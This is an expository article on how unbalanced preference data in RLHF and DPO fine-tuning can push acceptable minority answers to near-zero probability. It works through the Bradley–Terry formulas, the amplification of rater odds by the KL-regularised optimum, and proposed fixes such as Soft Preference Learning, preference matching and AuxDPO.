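# How unbalanced preference data can remove acceptable answers from a fine-tuned language model

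## Preference data, response classes and what near-zero probability means

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Before this stage, developers train a base model to continue text from the internet, books and other sources, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example answers. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and each reply is one draw from those probabilities. Preference fine-tuning shifts probability towards answers that raters liked and away from answers they liked less. Sometimes an acceptable answer loses so much probability that the model almost never gives it.

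Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate the training data with the prompt "Please suggest a drink", which can be answered with coffee or tea. Suppose a company collects 1,000 comparisons of the two and raters pick coffee in 950. No rater has called tea wrong, and many who picked coffee might have been happy with either. A model trained on these records could reasonably suggest tea one time in twenty, in line with the raters' choices, or half the time, since both answers are fine. It could also suggest tea only one time in a million. The result depends partly on the data and partly on the formula that training optimises.

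Coffee answers and tea answers are two response classes. A response class is a set of answers to a prompt that share a relevant feature, such as a viewpoint, a method of solving a problem, or a refusal to help. Tea is the minority acceptable response, meaning a legitimate answer from a class that the data favours less often.

### How a preference pair comes about

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers usually collect preference data. They sample two or more answers to the same prompt, preferably from the model being trained or a close relative. A rater says which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The training code then typically keeps only which answer the rater preferred, labelling that one "chosen" and the other "rejected". A human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while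 a comparison by a language model costs less than a cent, so many projects use AI labels. Where software can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers don't need a judge. They use a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

Outside those checkable cases, "chosen" only means better than the alternatives shown. Lambert notes that the answers in a comparison may all be correct or all be incorrect. The label also doesn't record how strong the preference is, so a rater who slightly prefers coffee and one who thinks tea is a terrible idea produce the same data.

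To study what such records leave out, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark answers as acceptable or not, without ranking them, with three answers per prompt and three raters for each. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two raters approved of two or more answers. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, which is right for Malaya, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The count of 85 mostly reflects lenient raters, because they accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and approving answers at random at that rate would produce about the same count. Even so, a dataset that keeps only the winner contains nothing to distinguish an acceptable loser from an unacceptable one. The answers in the third position came top on 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73.

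### From pairs to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into numbers. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Coffee's win rate of 95% corresponds to a gap of about 2.94, and a win rate of 51% to a gap of 0.04. A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score instead of text. Developers fit it to make the labels in the dataset as likely as possible.

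Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so there is no score at which an answer stops being acceptable. The gap of 2.94 between coffee and tea could equally be the gap between a sound proof and a botched one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that assuming preferences depend only on these gaps is also restrictive. For any three answers A, B and C, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Real preferences need not obey that rule, and a bigger model does not remove the mismatch.

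Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to earn a high score from the reward model while staying close to the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

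where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become than it was under the reference model, averages this over the model's own answers, and multiplies by $\beta$. A small $\beta$ makes large moves cheap.

Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51 to 49 split, where the majority answer scores only slightly higher, yet a model that maximises the average score never gives the other one. They call this extreme outcome "preference collapse". With the penalty, the optimum keeps some probability on tea, but that probability shrinks exponentially as the score gap grows relative to $\beta$. The protection is limited, because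 dropping tea altogether incurs a penalty of only $0.69\beta$ if the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

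This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model used as its score. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Wills and colleagues note that both answers can lose probability in the process. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 10%, and training cuts the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls, and almost 15 percentage points of probability move to answers outside the pair. Lambert reports that researchers suspect this probability goes to behaviour the training data doesn't cover, and adds that the practical effect is not well known.

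DPO also constrains the model more loosely. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that its KL constraint holds only at the exact optimum, not during the training that leads to it. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the objective has no explicit signal to raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the comparisons.

### Four ways for one class to dominate

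*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes a preference dataset as the product of three distributions: one over prompts, one over the answers to each prompt, and one over labels. "Unbalanced data" can mean that a response class is over-represented in any of these, and among the answers this can happen in two ways.

The obvious way is for a class to be preferred in most of the labels, as coffee is in 950 out of 1,000. Which class is preferred depends on who is rating and where. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three collections of human feedback, and in two of them raters favour the more polite answer. In the third, made up of votes from a public site for comparing chatbots, they apparently do not.

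A class can also appear in more comparisons than other classes, whatever its win rate. One common recipe pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. With four candidates, the top answer appears in every pair and each of the others in a third of them on average. This would be harmless if preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry assumption exactly and the model could represent the scores, because extra comparisons would only measure the same gap more precisely. When preferences do not fit, the trained model is a compromise, and pairs with more comparisons influence it more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which raising one answer's share of the sampled data from 2% to 4% flips DPO's ranking of two *other* answers, even with unlimited data.

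Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, consider the message "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates offers only secular replies, the dataset will contain no comparison that could reveal this difference in preferences. They tested 21 models on everyday prompts, drawing four answers at a time, as a rater would see them. On average, only 15% of these sets contained even one answer that leaned towards religious or traditional values. Another language model classified the answers, with an accuracy of 80 to 91% on labelled examples, so the 15% figure is approximate. The shortage is still clear when compared with their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, which found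 that preferences varied widely within every country.

Unbalanced data can also remove acceptable answers when every comparison is fair. Suppose most prompts in the dataset mention breakfast, and coffee is the better answer to nearly all of them. Because the same parameters produce the model's answers to every prompt, the model may learn to suggest coffee at midnight too. Safety training carries the same risk, with more serious consequences, since refusing may be right for most prompts in the data but wrong for most prompts that users send.

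Real datasets mix these routes, but each needs a different fix. New raters can't restore an answer that no model sampled, and balanced labels on prompts about breakfast don't help with prompts set at midnight.

### Coverage, diversity and wrong answers

Coverage is the share of acceptable response classes that a model produces with usable probability. Diversity is how much its answers to one prompt differ from each other. If the prompt asks for a hot drink, a model that suggests coffee, lemonade and cola is more diverse than one that alternates between coffee and tea, but it has worse coverage because only one of its answers is acceptable.

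In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They wrote 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check, and drew 100 answers per task from pretrained models and their released instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, more than 70% of the tuned models' answers were valid, but the tuned Qwen and Gemma models produced only five or six distinct valid answers in 100 draws. The pretrained models' answers varied far more, but less than 20% were valid. Averaged over three model families, the pretrained models produced 5.8 distinct valid answers and the tuned models 11.7, so the more diverse models had poorer coverage. With three worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained models produced more distinct valid answers than the tuned models, 37.2 against 21.5. The tuned models had gone through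 several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from preference data.

Results on "diversity" therefore depend heavily on what is counted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study of code generation in which preference-tuned models produced less variety in wording and syntax but a wider range of working programs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) holds the final answer constant on reasoning tasks and measures only variation in strategy.

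Preference training is partly meant to remove answers. Before training, a model may give some probability to a made-up citation or a dangerous dose of a medicine. Pushing these probabilities towards zero reduces diversity without making any user worse off. The loss matters when a competent judge would have accepted the removed answers, so measuring it requires a test of acceptability that is independent of the preference labels, which only record which answer won.

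### How near to zero

Any particular long answer is improbable, because a model computes its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments). If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. "Near-zero" is therefore only informative when it describes the total probability of a class of answers, such as all those that suggest tea.

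If a class has total probability $q$, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ independent draws is $1-(1-q)^k$.

| Probability of the class | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If the probability of tea is one in a million, it takes about 693,000 responses to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. A service that answered the drinks question ten million times a day would still suggest tea about ten times a day, but a person who asks once or twice will almost certainly not see it.

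Researchers use the same formula, called pass@k, to score models on problems with checkable solutions, where $q$ is the probability of producing *any* correct solution. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that pass@k does not measure how that probability is spread across different correct solutions. A model that is right half the time gets the same score whether it uses one method or ten. They trained a small model on school mathematics in two ways. One left the wording of the correct solutions about 15% less varied than the other did, but they found no detectable difference in success within 8 or 32 attempts.

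A class of answers that never appears in a small sample may still have substantial probability. If it is absent from $n$ draws, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a more probable class would appear at least once in at least 95% of such samples. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an experiment that drew ten answers to each of 200 questions. All ten answers fell into one cluster of similar wording for 28.5% of the questions with a tuned Qwen model, against 1% with its pretrained counterpart. On any single question, however, other answers could still have a combined probability of about a quarter after ten matching draws (the $3/n$ shortcut, which is rough for so few draws, gives 30%). Showing with the same confidence that a class has a probability below one in a million would take about three million draws in which it never appears.

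Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, is a poor way to recover the rare answers. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) explains that valid and invalid tokens are mixed together past the few most probable ones, so a temperature high enough to reach the remaining valid tokens also lets in invalid ones. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values that the answers expressed.

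It worked much better to ask for variety. When they told a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but left it out by default. The probability $q$ therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a tiny value under the plain prompt does not prove that training erased anything. Checking requires asking for the missing answer, which most users of the plain prompt won't do because they would first have to know it was missing.

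## An 80 to 20 split among raters becomes a million to one

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer coffee, 20% prefer tea, and the reference model suggests each half the time. In preference training with a KL penalty at a common setting, the model that maximizes the training objective suggests tea about once in a million replies. Training can therefore nearly eliminate tea even if every label is honest and the reward model is perfect.

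### The best possible policy

Researchers call a model's probabilities over answers its policy. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The score $r(y)$ is the same number as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm. With the constant $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the objective becomes

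$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The first term does not depend on the model in training. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to treat this kind of training as movement towards a fixed target, the reference model tilted by the reward.

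Dividing the probability of answer A by that of answer B gives the odds between them, and $Z$ cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A. So

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this as Proposition 3.1, in the equivalent form $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. The result also holds for DPO, because the DPO loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in log-odds equals the log-odds of the raters' choices. It assumes that each pair has enough labels to estimate $p$, since a single label records only which answer won.

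### Raising the raters' odds to a power

An 80 to 20 split means odds of 4 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, and $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576. The table gives the minority answer's share at the optimum when the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

| Raters who prefer the majority answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.0001% | effectively zero |
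| 55% | 45% | 12% | 0.0000002% |
| 51% | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |

The model reproduces the raters' shares only in the first column. The other two columns use values of $\beta$ within the usual range for both RLHF and DPO, which Slocum and colleagues put between 0.01 and 0.1. The drinks company's 950 votes for coffee out of 1,000 would give a worse result than any row here. At $\beta=0.1$, its model would suggest tea about once in six trillion replies.

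The bottom row is perhaps the most worrying. If raters are evenly divided, 1,000 comparisons will often split 51 to 49 by chance, and at $\beta=0.01$ that is enough to make the less-chosen answer almost disappear.

In the 80 to 20 case, a model that goes from choosing coffee and tea equally often to always choosing coffee raises its average score by 0.69, half the gap between the two scores. The penalty for dropping tea is $0.69\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the gain is ten times the penalty.

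Differences in reward are amplified in the same way when the rewards don't come from preference data. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which has a reward 0.1 higher. At $\beta=0.001$, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

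*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against collapse, because any answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum. That is true, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero, and the minority answer in the top right cell of the table has a probability of about one in $10^{60}$.

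### What the reference model passes on

The other factor in the odds comes from the reference model, and $\beta$ does not change it. Xiao and colleagues show that this factor can also cause preference collapse, even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time and tea 1%, while 80% of raters prefer tea. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds without amplifying them. The final odds are 99 to 4 in favour of coffee, so tea gets only 3.9% of the answers. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 favours tea too strongly and leaves coffee with about 0.01%. A value near 0.23 would give 80 to 20 on this prompt, but developers normally choose one $\beta$ for a whole training run, and every prompt would need its own.

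Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by drawing two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the answers' probabilities. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length cause the imbalance. If so, the finding overstates the imbalance between classes of response. A long recommendation of tea can be a billion times less likely than a short recommendation of coffee even when the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

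The reference odds matter most when the answers are equally good. Training on mathematics often gives every correct solution a reward of 1 and every incorrect solution a reward of 0. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the reward factor between two correct solutions is then exactly 1. If the reference model uses one method nine times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, at any $\beta$. Weakening the penalty removes wrong solutions but leaves the ratio between the two correct methods unchanged.

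They also work out when two answers end up equally likely:

$$R(y_2)-R(y_1)=\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the method that starts at one ninth of its rival's probability needs 0.22 of extra reward to become equally probable. Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds this bonus automatically. It picks one good and probable answer as an anchor, then adjusts the reward of every other answer above a quality threshold so that the target distribution gives them all the same probability. They report that it improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. However, a correctness check can supply the threshold MARA needs, but Bradley–Terry scores can't, because they only measure differences between answers.

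### Does another penalty help?

KL is one of a family of measures of distance between distributions, called f-divergences. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reference odds still multiply the result when any other f-divergence replaces KL. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, conclude that the choice is a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse when software checks the answers.

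An example with forward KL shows that the two findings are compatible. Forward KL swaps the two distributions in the penalty, so the average is taken over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-R(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the 80 to 20 split with equal reference odds, the minority answer gets 3.5% at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.36% at $\beta=0.01$. Both figures are well below the 20% of raters who preferred that answer, but thousands of times larger than what ordinary KL leaves.

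With forward KL, equally rewarded answers still keep the odds they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues also find that common settings still tend to put most of the probability in one high-reward region, so they consider the reward and the penalty's strength more important than the penalty's type.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make the model's answers follow the raters' shares exactly. They write the penalty as an unknown function $R(\pi)$ of the answer's probability, require the optimum to be $e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$, and arrive at a differential equation:

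$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0$$

Its solutions are $-\log\pi$ plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ over answers is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. So exact matching means maximising the score plus the entropy, each with weight 1, and dropping the reference model.

In practice, dropping it produced unreadable text. Nearly all the strings that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible answers can't score them reliably. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The Llama-2-7B version sometimes wrote "thank" over and over.

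Their working version is a compromise that applies only the entropy term where the reference model gives an answer a reasonable probability, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. To test it, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's odds for two sampled answers and the reward model's odds, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

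Those are reductions of about 30% and 41%, but they come from different settings, $\beta=1$ for Llama and $\beta=0.1$ for OPT. At $\beta=0.1$, the Llama figure fell by only 13%. Substantial mismatch also remains. A model that put all its probability on one answer, when the reward model gave that answer 21%, would score 1.57.

Users probably would not have noticed more variety. Entropy fell in both main comparisons, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, while the average answer more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their compromise may concentrate the model on answers above the probability threshold.

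Exact matching has another problem, even with perfect training. The formula divides probability among individual strings. If there are twice as many sensible ways to suggest coffee as to suggest tea, and raters like them all equally, the matched model suggests coffee two-thirds of the time.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but limit its influence. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

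$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures how improbable the model's answers are under the reference model, and this is the part that discourages gibberish. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, so anyone who weakens the pull of the reference model also weakens the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a weight of its own, $\alpha$, and the optimum becomes

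$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$ the raters' odds stay the same, and with $\beta=0.1$ the reference odds shrink to their tenth root. In the earlier example, where the reference model favours coffee 99 to 1 and 80% of raters favour tea, tea now gets 72% of the answers instead of 3.9%. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard RLHF or DPO.

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. One demonstration used a prompt for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 added variety but also many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2 varied the stories with far less damage to the text.

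Slocum and colleagues then trained a Mistral-7B model on general chat preferences and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Method | GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 85.3% | 28.0% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 80.2% | 30.6% |
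| Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 81.1% | 29.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 74.4% | 31.9% |

Variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, but it hurt on medium ones, and DPO was also better on most easy problems. The gain on GSM8K depended heavily on the ratio. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by almost ten points at a ratio of 1.1 but lost by nearly six at 1.2. Min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, can provide some of the benefit without retraining. When Slocum and colleagues added it, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on the hard MATH problems.

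None of these winning models was close to proportional. With $\beta=0.1$, a ratio of 1.1 means $\alpha=0.11$, and an 80 to 20 split leaves the minority answer with about one chance in 300,000. Even the ratio of 2 in the doctor stories leaves it with only a 0.1% chance. Proportional answers would need a ratio of 10. The experiments therefore support a modest move away from DPO but offer little evidence about how full proportionality would affect a model's answers.

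### How close training gets to the optimum

The first table describes a finished optimisation, but real training usually stops earlier. In the 80 to 20 example at $\beta=0.1$, a model that has moved from an even split to 99 to 1 has already achieved about 99% of the available improvement in the objective. A developer watching the training curve would see no reason to continue to a million to one, because so little improvement remains. But for a user, a 1% chance of seeing tea is very different from a 0.0001% chance. Measurements on trained models matter because the formula predicts the direction of the change much better than the exact probabilities.

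Stopping early lessens the bias, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, but the training target is still just as biased. It can also leave the probabilities of equally good answers further apart than they would be at the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies how probabilities change during training. In its simplified model, the push on an answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward.

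Suppose two equally good correct answers start at 40% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the rest. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. Training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the more common answer's lead grows. The proof covers an idealised learner without a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty opposes this drift but needs careful tuning. Their remedy divides each reward by how often that outcome appears among the sampled answers, so common answers no longer get a larger push. In a toy grid with several equally good destinations, standard reinforcement learning settled mostly on one, while the corrected version reached them all.

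The scale of the learned scores matters as much as $\beta$, because the optimum depends only on the ratio between them. The table assumes that the reward model's gaps equal the raters' log-odds. If a poorly fitted reward model produced gaps a tenth of that size, $\beta=0.1$ would cancel the error and preserve the 80 to 20 split. If overfitting doubled the gaps, the same $\beta$ would give odds of about a trillion to one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ may sometimes correct for a badly scaled reward model. A value of $\beta$ quoted for RLHF therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. This argument applies less to DPO, which has no separate reward model to rescale.

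### When 20% of raters should mean 20% of answers

Sometimes the minority is wrong. If a fifth of raters misread a proof and choose the flawed one, a proportional model will produce flawed proofs a fifth of the time. Raising the odds to a high power acts like a majority vote and removes the errors. Slocum and colleagues give this as a possible reason why quality drops when $\alpha$ is large. They note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, one of the preference datasets they used, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste.

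Even for matters of taste, users don't always want proportional answers. If 80% of users want coffee and 20% want tea, a model that always suggests coffee satisfies 80% of them. A model that suggests tea to a random fifth satisfies only 68%, because most of the people it offers tea wanted coffee. Asking users, or mentioning both drinks, would do better than either approach. The labels would also look the same whether a fifth of people always chose tea or everyone chose it one time in five. Losing tea would matter to that fifth in the first case, but to hardly anyone in the second.

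Proportions matter more when people use the model to learn about a population. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always names the majority choice would not show how large the minority is. Slocum and colleagues give a similar example about the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With an even-handed reference model and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy chooses the minimum wage 99.996% of the time, so a reader who asks the question several times would conclude that there is no debate.

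When a model gets several attempts at a problem, keeping the rarer answer reasonably likely matters more than preserving its exact share. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. At $\beta=0.1$, the probability of the coordinate method falls to 1.7%, so the model has a 16% chance of trying it at least once in ten attempts. That chance would be 99% if the method kept its original 40% share, and 89% if its share were 20%.

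*MaD-RL* (2026) separates this choice from the preference labels. It takes a target distribution as input, counts how often the model's sampled answers fall into each category, and rewards the model for moving those frequencies towards the target. The target can be 80 to 20, an even split or anything else, but somebody has to decide which is right for each kind of question.

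## The same preferences with different pair counts

A dataset can record preferences accurately and still teach a model the wrong ranking because some pairs of answers appear more often than others. This happens when the model can't match every win rate in the data, so training ends in a compromise between them.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give the exact form of that compromise. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons, $p^*_{ij}$ the true chance that a rater prefers $i$, and $p_{ij}(\theta)$ the chance implied by a model with parameters $\theta$. Given plenty of labels, DPO chooses the parameters that minimise

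$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(\theta)\big)$$

The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If some setting of the parameters makes every term zero, the counts have no effect. Otherwise, the counts determine how heavily errors on one pair weigh against errors on another. A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the fit to usually be imperfect.

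### Three answers and one adjustable number

Their example has three answers, called coffee, tea and cola here, with true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so tea is the best. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives coffee, tea and cola probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each has probability 1/3. Raising $\theta$ favours coffee and lowering it favours tea, but either way cola ends up between them. The model therefore can't express the true order of tea, coffee, cola.

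Each pair of drinks, taken alone, would prefer a different value of $\theta$ (with $\beta=1$):

| Pair | True score gap | Gap in the model | Best $\theta$ for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee minus tea | −1 | $2\theta$ | −0.5 |
| Tea minus cola | 2 | $-\theta$ | −2 |
| Coffee minus cola | 1 | $\theta$ | 1 |

Two of the pairs favour tea. The comparison between coffee and cola works against tea, because this model can rank coffee above cola only by ranking tea last. The outcome depends on how often that comparison appears.

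| Method | Coffee–tea, tea–cola, coffee–cola comparisons | Coffee | Tea | Cola | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. With 50 comparisons between coffee and cola, DPO makes the best answer the least likely, and the model's average score drops below where it started. According to the formula, DPO begins to favour coffee when the coffee–cola pair reaches 19 comparisons, if the other two pairs have five each. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses the true win rates and finds the exact minimum of the loss.

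The unbalanced pair counts reverse the ranking, but tea still has a 21% probability. Someone who asked this model for a drink ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing tea at least once. However, the table assumes $\beta=1$, and the fit only determines the product $\beta\theta$, which is about 0.4 in the unbalanced case. With the weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the same data would give $\theta=4$, leaving tea with 0.03% and coffee with 98%.

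A model with one parameter is an extreme case. A large language model can usually make tea more likely on a single prompt without making coffee less likely than cola. Its conflicts are more likely to come from parameters shared between prompts. The example doesn't show how often those conflicts reverse a ranking.

Deliberately unequal pair counts can be useful, however, if the model can represent the true scores. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) make this assumption in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* and use unequal counts to save money. They generate a large pool of answers, which is cheap, and pay for labels only on the most informative pairs. Under their assumption, the choice of pairs changes how quickly DPO approaches the right policy, but not which policy it approaches. In experiments on film reviews and general chat, their designs needed fewer labels than common alternatives.

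### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the training data an adjustable number called an offset. When training compares two answers, each answer's offset is added to its score. The offsets fit the part of the preferences that the model can't express. Developers discard the offsets after training.

With no restriction, the offsets could fit all the preferences by themselves and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore only allows offsets that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, at least for small moves away from the reference model. In the drinks example, coffee and tea must have the same offset. Setting $\theta=-0.5$ gives coffee a score of −0.5, tea 0.5 and cola 0. Adding 1.5 to both coffee and tea produces the true scores of 1, 2 and 0. Every term in the weighted sum is now zero whatever the counts are, so AuxDPO gives the same answer for both datasets.

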